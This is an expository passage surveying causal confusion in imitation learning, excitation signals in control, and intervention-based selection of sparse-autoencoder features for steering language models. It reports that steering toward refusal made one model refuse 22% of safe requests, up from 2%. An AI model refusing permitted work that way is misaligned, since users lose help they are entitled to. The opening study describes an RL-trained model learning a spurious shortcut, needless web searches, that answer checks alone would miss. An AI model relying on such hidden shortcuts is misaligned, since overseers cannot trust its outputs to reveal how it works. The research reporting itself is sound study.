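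Language models trained by reinforcement learning can learn similar shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They attached a tag resembling a web-index entry to every factual question, then tested the trained model on school mathematics problems with and without the tag. The tag raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%, although searching does not help with such problems. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so checking only the answers would have missed the shortcut.

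Tags that suggested programming had little effect when attached to the mathematics problems instead. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model barely improved at mathematics during training and so had no reliable habit for the tag to trigger. When the cue was an instruction about the answer's format, the shortcut appeared if at least 80% of the training examples followed the pattern, but not if 70% did. They trained only one model per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Penalising unnecessary tool calls during training almost eliminated the effect.

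The walker's return of 902 with all its inputs may therefore overstate how safe it is to skip selection. The policy could be relying on some of the fifty distractors, and its return in an unchanged environment would not show this. Re-evaluating the trained policy with distractors that follow different patterns would test for it. A policy that ignores the distractors would earn the same return, and a policy with IBD's mask could be affected only by the one or two distractors the mask lets through.

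## When the agent cannot freely randomise its actions

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, instead of from rewards. The expert has already chosen every action, so the agent cannot randomise them. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the observation and uses that network as the policy. The operator of a running machine has a little more freedom, because small changes to the machine's actions or starting position may be acceptable even when random actions are not.

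### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from camera images. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well. On the road, the second network drives well, but the first brakes only when the lamp is already on.

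In this error, called causal confusion, the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. An imitator needs to know P(A | do(X = x)), the expert's response when someone sets input X from outside. Switching the lamp on by hand would show that the driver does not react to it. IBD instead identifies which inputs respond to the actions. It would therefore keep the lamp, which the imitator should ignore, and drop a traffic light, which the imitator needs.

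De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the observation, as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. The networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly with or without this addition, but those that had it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

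They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which one network received the car's past path and another did not. The network with the path predicted held-out actions better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. In both cases, choosing inputs by prediction error would have selected the worse driver.

### Asking the expert, or trying the masks

The remedy of de Haan and colleagues starts by training one network to imitate the expert under every possible mask. For each training example, they draw a random mask and give the network both the masked inputs and the mask itself. They then look for the best mask in one of two ways:

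- They run the policies, collect the states on which different masks disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. Masks that predict the answers well score highly.
- They run the policy with one mask for a whole episode and record the return. A linear regression of return on the mask's entries determines which masks to try more often.

The second method randomises which inputs the policy uses, but the policy still chooses the actions. It needs the total reward from each episode. Both methods found the correct mask on the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot. Running the policies took tens of episodes, while GAIL, a method that trains an imitator to produce trajectories like the expert's, took about 1,500 on the hopper. On Atari, running the policies removed the damage in two of the three games, but expert queries did not help.

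The regression avoids testing all 2ⁿ masks by giving each input its own weight. If two inputs are duplicates and either is enough, the regression on random masks gives both a positive weight, so the search does not discard both, as testing one input at a time can. But the search may start slowly when many inputs are necessary. If the robot arm needed all six of its measurements, only one random mask in 64 would include them all.

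A mask also needs causes and distractors to be in separate inputs. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the car's three inputs with a random rotation, its return fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that separated inputs are unnecessary, and prove that the mapping from the true causes to the action remains well defined even when the inputs influence each other. Their proof does not show that a mask can separate a cause from a distractor when both are mixed into a single number, as in the rotation test.

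Their method nevertheless worked on a modern policy for a simulated two-armed robot. The robot learned to pass a cube from one arm to the other with six other cubes in view. When the researchers removed those six cubes, the standard policy's performance dropped sharply, while the version with the mask search did much better. That version performed about as well as a policy trained on varied scenes and needed no extra demonstrations.

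Eye tracking can replace some of the questions to the expert. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) trains a network by rewarding it for being most active in the parts of the image where the expert looked. Its improvement over behaviour cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's on Atari and 76% larger in a driving simulator. The method assumes that the expert does not look at irrelevant objects, though the researchers acknowledge that this sometimes happens.

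### The copycat problem

A policy that receives past observations can often infer the expert's previous action from them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows why a policy might learn to repeat that action, using the example of a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes for many steps and then accelerates for many more. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every recorded step except the one where the light turns green, but it would never set off if it drove a real car.

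They expect this copycat problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the history reveals the previous one. To test for it, they cloned experts on six simulated robots, using two successive sets of joint positions as input. They then trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six robots, with a prediction error 8 times smaller on the hopper and 38 times smaller on the humanoid. Some clones controlling the cheetah robot never started moving.

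Removing the history is a poor solution, because a single set of joint positions does not contain the velocities. Clones with two observations did better than clones with one on five of the six robots. Removing every trace of the previous action also goes too far, since it shares useful information with the next action. Wen and colleagues therefore train the encoding e to minimise

I(previous action; e | next action)

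which is the information that e carries about the previous action beyond what the next action already gives. An adversary network tries to recover the previous action from e and the next action, and the encoder learns to make it fail. A second penalty limits the total information in e.

The hopper's results show how misleading prediction error can be:

| Policy | Error in predicting the expert (× 10⁻³) | Return |
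|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone with history | 0.89 | 293 |
| Clone with the adversary | 9.48 | 683 |

The second clone was ten times worse at predicting the expert but earned more than twice the return. Adding the information penalty raised the return to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert, which also received the velocities. With camera images, the improvement was not significant.

*BPP* (2026) reports that adding history still often lowers performance in robot imitation, both because policies copy past actions and because they pick up other irrelevant patterns in long sequences. But more information can help if it includes what the expert was responding to. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), robots that pulled objects out of clutter were gentler when their policies also received force measurements.

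### Confounding or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute these failures to covariate shift and dispute that they are about causes at all. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs the policy encounters while the right response to each input stays the same. A driving policy that brakes by mistake changes its next input. If it relies on its previous action, it brakes again and soon reaches situations that the expert never recorded. With an error rate of ε per step, the total loss over T steps can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bounds are 10 and 0.1.

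They point out that the supposed confounder in de Haan and colleagues' analysis, the previous state and action, is fully recorded. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, behaviour cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy. They also repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, and report that better optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results.

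This criticism of those experiments is fair, but the coverage condition matters. If the lamp always lights up in the same image as the braking, no recording shows a driver braking with the lamp off, and more recordings of the same kind would not reveal which of the two matters.

Spencer and colleagues accept that an unrecorded common cause would be a problem even with unlimited data. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, give an example with only one decision, so feedback cannot affect the result. A traveller chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds three times in four, and an exposed one, which succeeds only in calm weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time during the recordings, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert takes whichever route it is facing. The imitator does not know which way the expert is facing but has a compass whose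 reading the wind reverses.

In the recordings, the compass is usually right about the expert's direction, so the best prediction is to follow it. When the wind later blows three quarters of the time, the compass sends the imitator down the exposed route mostly when it is windy:

| Policy | Success, wind ¼ of the time | Success, wind ¾ of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
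| Ignores the compass, matches the expert's frequencies | 0.750 | 0.583 |

The recordings include every combination of inputs and actions. Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting the recorded situations, a common remedy for covariate shift, still returns the policy that follows the compass.

They find both faults in longer tasks. In a medium-sized maze with a similar compass, behaviour cloning never reached the goal, while a version without the compass succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 88% for the expert. In a larger maze, the version without the compass succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 56% for the expert, because small errors carried it away from the recorded routes. The researchers supplied the causal diagram needed to leave out the compass.

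Noisy records have a similar effect to a missing cause. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that when the log contains inaccurate measurements of the state, behaviour cloning can converge to a biased policy. If the log does contain what the expert responded to, more varied data or a better-trained network may be enough.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe the whole family of failures as unsolved, whichever name one prefers, and note that each case has so far needed its own fix. Their own case concerns a small network that corrects a large robot model. A human operator takes over when the robot errs, and the small network learns the difference

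correction = operator's action − large model's action

If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly. Guo and colleagues prove that the small network's task is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, which a small network with little data cannot do. They therefore remove that input. In a socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the robot's success rate from 10% to 53%. Removing the input works only if the small network cannot compute the large model's action from the images, because otherwise the same equivalence holds.

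### Changing the start, the simulator or the question

Engineers who cannot randomise the actions can sometimes randomise the starting state instead, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues do in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). Suppose a coin toss decides whether the brake lamp is on at the start of each recording, regardless of the road conditions. At the first step, no earlier braking connects the lamp to the road, so the driver's response shows whether the lamp matters.

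Their method needs no rewards, causal diagram or further questions to the expert, but someone must set the starting state, and the inputs must keep the different factors separate. Under their assumptions, they prove that it never masks an input that influences the expert, and that varying the starting state lets it mask more of the inputs that don't. They demonstrated it on a cart with a pole and on a reaching arm. Evidence accumulates slowly because a recording of a thousand steps has only one randomised start.

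A simulator allows much broader experiments. CREST, a method that Lee presents in a doctoral thesis on robot manipulation, changes properties of a simulated scene to identify which ones a policy needs. It then trains a policy with those properties as inputs and transfers it to the real robot. Unlike an action test, CREST can detect that a target's position matters even though no action moves the target.

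The simulator must represent the relevant relationships correctly, even if its sizes and forces are inaccurate. For example, a real light sensor might be linked to the robot's schedule through the time of day, and a simulator without that link could not reveal it. In simulated block stacking and crate opening, policies that used the inputs CREST selected needed less training data and performed better under changed conditions. The block-stacking policies also transferred better to a real robot without further training.

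In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020), Volodin, Wichers and Nixon let the agent choose its own experiments by rewarding it for actions that expose errors in its current causal model. They then use the new data to correct the model. Suppose an agent has always switched on a lamp before opening a door, and its model treats the lamp as the cause of the door opening. Opening the door with the lamp off would expose the mistake, but a random agent may rarely reach the door, and an agent trained on the ordinary reward has no reason to try this.

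In a grid world, data collected this way produced better causal models than data from a random policy or a policy trained for the task. The approach assumes that the agent can safely try the revealing actions. It also does not protect against a hidden cause that influences both the agent's choices and the outcomes, because the agent still chooses its actions based on what it observes. Rewarding surprising outcomes could also draw the agent towards noise that no model can predict.

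### A small signal on top of the controller

An engineer can also leave the controller running and add a small random signal r to its output. In system identification, this is called an excitation signal. The earlier feedback loop becomes

y = Gu + v

u = −Ky + r

where u is the input, y the output and v a disturbance. Regressing y on u without the signal gave −1/K, whatever the true effect G was. Now the engineer can use the part of u that came from r:

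G = Cov(r, y) / Cov(r, u)

With K = 4 and G = 2, solving the two equations gives u = (r − 4v)/9 and y = (2r + v)/9. The ratio of the covariances is (2/9)/(1/9) = 2, which equals G. If the actuator is unplugged, the same calculation gives 0.

The engineer chooses observation dimensions by testing whether each later measurement depends on r, ignoring the rest of the action. Hidden causes that influence the controller do not influence r, so the test does not need the complete record of the state that conditioning on the state would require.

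The signal must be independent of everything else, and the log must include it. It also has to reach the machine, but an actuator already at its limit cuts off part of it. Like any probe, the signal reveals only effects that occur in the states the controller visits.

### Comparing logs instead of experimenting

Sometimes the variation that an engineer would have introduced is already present in existing data. Consider the earlier system with a delay,

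y(t + 1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + noise

where a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The log from the controller u = −0.6y showed only that each output is 0.6 times the last one, plus noise. If an older log used the controller u = −0.2y, the factor in that log is 0.8. The engineer then has two equations:

a − 0.6b = 0.6

a − 0.2b = 0.8

Their only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The change of controller served as an experiment, as long as the machine itself stayed the same. If wear had reduced a from 0.9 to 0.8 in the second log, the engineer would find b = 0.25, half the true effect.

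In *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025), Levine, Stone and Zhang use differences between policies to learn from video without recorded actions. Suppose one person moves a robot forwards at 80% of steps and another at 30%. The robot's position changes differently in the two sets of videos, while the ducks on a nearby pond behave the same way in both. Comparing the videos therefore separates the controllable part from the background.

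The method, CRAFT, has guarantees on how much data it needs, but the paper that introduced it demonstrates it only on a toy example. It follows the same logic as IBD and fails in the same circumstances: when the two people have identical habits, or when something else, such as the season, also differs between the sets of videos.

Logs can also differ because the environment changed. Invariant prediction looks for a set of inputs whose relationship to a target stays the same in every environment. Take a driver who brakes harder when the car ahead is closer, and a noisy sensor on the brake pedal:

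braking = closeness + noise

sensor = braking + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. Closeness has variance 1 in the first town and 3 in the second, where traffic is more varied. The slope for predicting braking from closeness is 1 in both towns, so closeness passes the test. The slope for predicting braking from the sensor is 2/3 in the first town and 4/5 in the second, so the sensor alone fails. Closeness and the sensor together also pass, but a cautious analyst keeps only closeness, the one variable in every passing set.

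The result depends on what changed between the towns. If only the sensor's noise had differed, the distribution of braking would have been the same in both. The empty set of inputs would then have passed too, leaving the analyst with no inputs to keep. If the two towns had been identical, even the sensor alone would have passed.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020). They look for the causes of the return, using environments that share underlying dynamics but produce different observations. They prove that their method finds these causes with high probability for certain classes of environments. Their policies and models also generalised better to new environments than those trained without the invariance requirement.

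Differences between environments can replace an intervention if they change the inputs under test but not the relationship of interest. They cannot reveal a hidden cause that links a sensor to the target in the same way everywhere. If the relationship itself changes, for example because drivers in the second town brake later, the true cause will fail the test along with the distractors.

An instrumental variable meets similar conditions within a single log. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a naive learner might conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change prices but, Shao assumes, affect sales only through the price. Comparing sales at different fuel costs then shows the effect of the price. The signal r plays the same role in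 the feedback loop, but the engineer knows it is independent because a random number generator produced it.

### What caution costs

Independent random torques reverse direction about every second step, which can strain gears and drive an arm into nearby objects. A walking robot would probably fall. A physical robot can break itself in a second, so the length of a probe matters more than it does in simulation. At 50 steps per second, the random half of IBD's default probe would take just over five minutes, plus the time to reset the robot before each trajectory.

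A smaller signal is gentler but needs more data. Suppose a measurement changes by b times the action, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. If the signal has standard deviation s, the standard error of the estimated effect after n steps is

σ / (s√n)

To make the effect five times as large as its standard error, the engineer needs

n = 25σ² / (b²s²)

steps. Let the permitted actions run from −1 to 1, and let σ equal b, so that the largest action shifts the measurement by one standard deviation of the noise. A signal drawn uniformly from a range of ±L has variance L²/3, which gives:

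| Range of the random signal | Steps needed | Time at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 (full randomisation) | 75 | 1.5 seconds |
| ±0.1 | 7,500 | 2.5 minutes |
| ±0.01 | 750,000 | 4.2 hours |

Reducing the signal to a tenth of its size multiplies the number of steps needed by a hundred. A heavy machine may take even longer, because it hardly responds to a signal that changes fifty times a second. The engineer would have to hold each value for several steps, which leaves fewer independent values in the same number of steps.

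The calculation assumes the same noise in every row. Feedback does not change the comparison in the simple loop, where y = (2r + v)/9, because the controller shrinks the effects of the signal and the disturbance by the same factor. But a controller that measures a disturbance directly can cancel it without cancelling the signal.

The heating system that offsets the weather is such a case. When a signal of variance 0.01 is added to its output, the signal has 0.35 nats of mutual information with the room temperature and none with the weather. Fully random heating gave the same values with about a hundred times the variance. The small signal raises the standard deviation of the room temperature from 0.1 to 0.14, whereas fully random heating raises it to 1.4.

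## Choosing features inside a language model: by activation or by effect

The heating engineer had to keep the test signal small because people live in the building, but researchers who study language models can change any number inside the network by any amount, run it again on the same text and compare the outputs. They also use such changes to steer a model, for example towards refusing dangerous requests. But a model has many thousands of internal features, and many researchers still choose among them with a passive ranking.

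### Features, steering and ablation

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Each of its layers represents every token by a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the network uses it for many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active at once:

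a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is its reconstruction, and the function σ sets most entries of a to zero. Each entry of a shows how active one feature is, and the matching column of the matrix W_dec is that feature's direction. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to x, while ablation sets the feature's entry in a to zero.

As in control, researchers can rank features passively. They correlate a feature's activation with some behaviour, compare its average activation between two classes of text, or compute its mutual information with the behaviour. The prompt confounds these rankings because it influences both the features and the answer. In an intervention, researchers change the feature and measure the output, so the feature corresponds to the action in IBD and the output to the measurement.

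Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". FDFI, a passive importance score that allows for correlated features, had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd, an edit only a quarter as large, raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example for its contrast, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

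### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that detect patterns in the text from features that promote particular tokens in the model's output. They score both roles using a list of tokens, L, for each feature. To get L, they apply the logit lens, which converts the feature's direction into token scores in the same way that the model's final step converts activations, and keep the twenty highest-scoring tokens.

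For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and take the most strongly activating token from each. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

The output score requires an intervention. They give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. Let p be the probability of the highest-ranked token from L, r its rank and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

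P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P with the change − P without it

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 6,800 randomly chosen features, 100 from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

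One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for variants of the word "primary" and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words about hair. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High scores on both measures are not ideal either. A feature for "contact" scored high on both, and steering with it made the model repeat "lenses".

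When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of tokens from L in a steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random did not significantly improve the average. But the test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering makes the tokens in L more likely.

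### How much the filter improves steering

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. Another language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. The benchmark's creators had found SAE steering weak. Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without their filter:

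| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeated with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, which is about right compared with the scores AxBench reported. But their own run without the filter had already beaten those scores, which they suggest could be due to different test instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with that run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain over AxBench's reported score came from repeating the experiment rather than from the filter.

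The filtered averages also leave out every feature that failed the filter. If the only known feature for a concept has a low output score, a user can usefully predict that steering with it will probably fail, but still has no way to steer towards that concept.

Even so, the filter did better than a passive selection. AxBench had also chosen features by how well their activations picked out labelled texts containing the concept. Those features scored 0.186 at layer 20 and 0.143 at layer 31, almost the same as the original features.

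An output score takes about six seconds to compute on one graphics card, so scoring a layer of 16,000 features would take about 27 hours. This is a good reason to shortlist features with a faster method first.

### Correlation proposes, intervention prunes

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) shortlist features by correlation. They record each feature's highest activation while the model writes an answer, then correlate it with whether the answer was right. This needs no gradients or stored activations, and the whole procedure takes about nine minutes for 4,000 questions on one graphics card. They accept that some correlations will be spurious and rely on an intervention to expose them.

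The steering strength for each feature is its average activation over the correct answers. One version of the method steers with the single most correlated feature, and another with the most correlated feature from each layer. A pruned version starts from the second set and keeps only the features that improve results on validation questions when the researchers steer with them. On Gemma-2 2B, the percentages of correct or desired answers were:

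| Benchmark | No steering | One feature | One per layer | Pruned | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 | not reported |

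The pruning step tests each feature's effect, but it does not clearly account for the gains. The unpruned set did better on five of the eight benchmarks and the pruned set on the other three, often by less than the variation between runs. Pruning worked better on a larger model, LLaMA-3.1 8B. It also reduced side effects. On HarmBench, 9% of the answers changed by the pruned set got worse, compared with 19% for the unpruned set.

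Part of the improvement on MMLU probably comes from answering in the right format. Without steering, the model scored 55.4% when it could only reply A, B, C or D, almost the same as the best steered average. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, steering raised accuracy from 14.0% to 17.6% when the model could write anything, but only from 30.3% to 31.0% when it had to pick an option. Cho and colleagues reply that steering without the formatting features kept 89% of the gain on MMLU. That is relevant but not decisive, because a feature for medicine or mathematics might also make the model more likely to give a valid answer.

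The control experiments are similarly ambiguous. Steering with random features, or with features chosen after shuffling the correctness labels, reduced MMLU accuracy to about 6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so this steering probably stopped the model from producing valid answers. Choosing features by correlation evidently avoids destructive ones, but a selection method should do more than that.

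Steering improves results on HarmBench but also makes the model refuse more safe requests. In one run, steering at the standard strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60% and refusals of safe requests from 2% to 22%.

### Scoring one feature, steering with many

Most of these methods score features one at a time and then steer with a group. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested this approach with four passive scores: the difference in average activation between two classes of text, the difference in how often a feature is active, a combination of both, and mutual information. On tasks such as making text less toxic, success generally rose with the number of top-ranked features used, then levelled off or fell.

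They also built 32 sets, each with the top fifty features and fifty more drawn at random from the next hundred. Some of these sets beat the top hundred features. The best of 32 random sets does well partly by luck, so this is weak evidence that a better selection method exists, but it suggests that the exact order of the lower ranks matters little.

They attribute this to SAEs often splitting one concept among several similar features, some of which score high and others low. Duplicated measurements caused a related problem in control. Their remedy, NIFS, takes the top-ranked features and adds others with similar directions. It raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, score and task in the main comparison, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. Because NIFS does not test any feature's effect, these results show that a better passive criterion helps a little,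 but not how much an intervention would add.

Ranking features by their individual effects can fail too. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) chose 300 SAE features by how often they were active and how strongly they correlated with correct answers, then ablated each one. Each ablation changed calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by an average of about 0.01 percentage points. Steering with the 128 features that had the best ablation results lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. CorrSteer brought no significant gain on the same kind of task with DeepSeek-7B.

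Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread across many features. A network they trained on all of a layer's activations raised DeepSeek's accuracy on MMLU from 50.8% to 54.0%. Because this network adjusts the answer probabilities after DeepSeek has computed them, the result shows only that the activations can be used to predict correct answers. Changing the activations might not make DeepSeek produce them.

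### Effects that the data cannot determine

Guo and colleagues ask whether any passive score, however sophisticated, could determine the effect of an intervention. Let H be the activations for all tokens after the first, F(H) the log-probability of the right answer on a standard scale, and Δ(H) the change that the researcher makes. To first order, the average effect over prompts is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

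where the gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. They call α the intervention attribution. Software can compute the gradient with one backward pass through the network per prompt.

Activations and outputs alone may not be enough to find α. For example, suppose every prompt in a log produces the activations (0, 0) or (1, 0), with outputs 0 and 1 respectively. The function F = x₁ fits the log perfectly, but so does F = x₁ + t x₂ for any number t, because x₂ was always 0. Adding 1 to x₂ changes the output by t, so the log doesn't determine the size or sign of that effect. This example has no hidden cause, and recording the same prompts again would not help.

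The general theorem uses the set V of all directions that one can build from differences between observed activations. If the average edit does not lie in V, functions that fit the data equally well imply every possible value of α, so no score computed from the activations and outputs can determine even the sign of α. The theorem assumes that the analyst has no other information that rules out some of these functions. The network's weights provide such information, and the gradient uses it.

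The problem is similar to that of the heating controller that always acts the same way in the same weather. A layer's activations are a complete record of the state, because together they determine everything the later layers compute. But the features are functions of those activations, so conditioning on the state also fixes every feature and leaves no variation to compare.

In their own data, Guo and colleagues found that a median of over 99.9% of a steering edit, measured by length, lay outside V. However, they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group contained at most eleven prompts and V had at most ten dimensions. Their smallest model has 768 activations per token, and a random direction in that space would also lie more than 99% outside such a small V. The figure therefore applies only to these samples. Natural text as a whole varies along many more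 directions, and we don't know how many of the useful steering directions are among them.

### Three sources of error

To measure how far a passive method can go wrong, Guo and colleagues needed one that predicts the size of an effect, which a ranking does not. They used a linear probe, a regression of the output on the strength of a feature's direction in the last token's activations. If the slope is β and an edit changes that strength by u on average, the probe predicts a change of ρ = βu. The error splits exactly into three terms:

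ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

They give an example in which each term alone causes the error:

| Source of error | Activations across prompts | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | Attribution α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | x₁ and x₂ are always equal | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
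| Edit-gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −½ | −1 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. For x³ observed at x = −1 and x = 1, the straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations, or if the activations follow a normal distribution with variation in every direction.

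The omitted-variable term is the closest to confounding. Every prompt that raises x₁ also raises x₂, so the regression assigns the effect of x₂ to x₁, even though editing x₁ alone has no effect.

The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because the size of the edit depends on how active the feature was. In the example, ablation changes x by 0 in one prompt and by −2 in the other, and the output is sensitive to x only in the prompt with the larger change. Multiplying the average change by the average sensitivity, −1 × ½, does not account for this relationship. Steering by a fixed amount makes the same edit in every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

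The last example also shows a limitation of α. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 in one prompt and leaves it at 0 in the other, so the actual average effect is −½. The probe happens to match this exactly, but the gradient overstates the effect by a factor of two because the curve flattens on the way to zero.

### Probes and gradients on four models

Guo and colleagues compared the two predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks that included naming capitals, completing sentences and adding numbers. They selected features with FDFI on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. The first three numeric columns cover steering and give the median size of each quantity relative to the probe's slope β. The last two cover ablation and give the share of nonzero effects whose sign each method predicted correctly.

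| Model | Attribution | Stein residual | Omitted-variable term | Sign right, gradient | Sign right, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.046 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.032 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.028 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 97% | 35% |

The probe typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. Selecting features by the size of β itself raised the factor to between 130 and 400. For small steering steps, the gradient's predictions matched the measured effects almost exactly.

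The omitted-variable term compares two movements. Across ordinary prompts, a feature becomes stronger together with many other activations, whereas steering moves the activations only along the feature's own direction. The steering movement contributes α to the term, about 3% to 5% of β, so nearly all of the term must come from the activations that usually move with the feature. In that respect the error is ordinary confounding by the prompt. But adding the other activations to the regression would not have fixed it, because the steering direction lay almost wholly outside V and the data therefore contained hardly any information about movement along it.

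The success rate of 17% to 35% counts predictions of zero as wrong, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The probe uses only the last token, and many features are active only on earlier ones, so it predicts that ablating those features will have no effect. This problem affected roughly a third of the selected features on GPT-2 and the Gemma models. Probes that averaged over all tokens corrected most of these errors but still overstated the effects overall.

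The gradient's advantage shrinks as edits get larger. With a change as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still gave the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. Arad and colleagues compute output scores with a factor of ten, although on a somewhat different scale. For steering that strong, it is safer to run the model and measure the effect than to rely on the gradient.

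Using gradients also changed which features the researchers would choose. In 28 comparisons across the four models, attribution ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16, FDFI in three and the probe in one. Guo and colleagues then selected sets of up to ten features and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation on every task and model, and larger effects than FDFI's sets on every model except Gemma-2-2B.

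### What carries over from control

In language models, as in control, association can differ from effect, and the effect depends on the particular change. IBD can miss a dimension that two policies affect equally, and steering and ablation can give different results for the same feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this in a small artificial network where two concepts shared one direction with opposite signs. The SAE learned a single feature for both concepts, but it was active for only one. For the other, ablation had no effect because the feature was already inactive, yet steering in the negative direction worked well. In GPT-2, one of the seven features whose directions matched a concept was never active when the concept was present.

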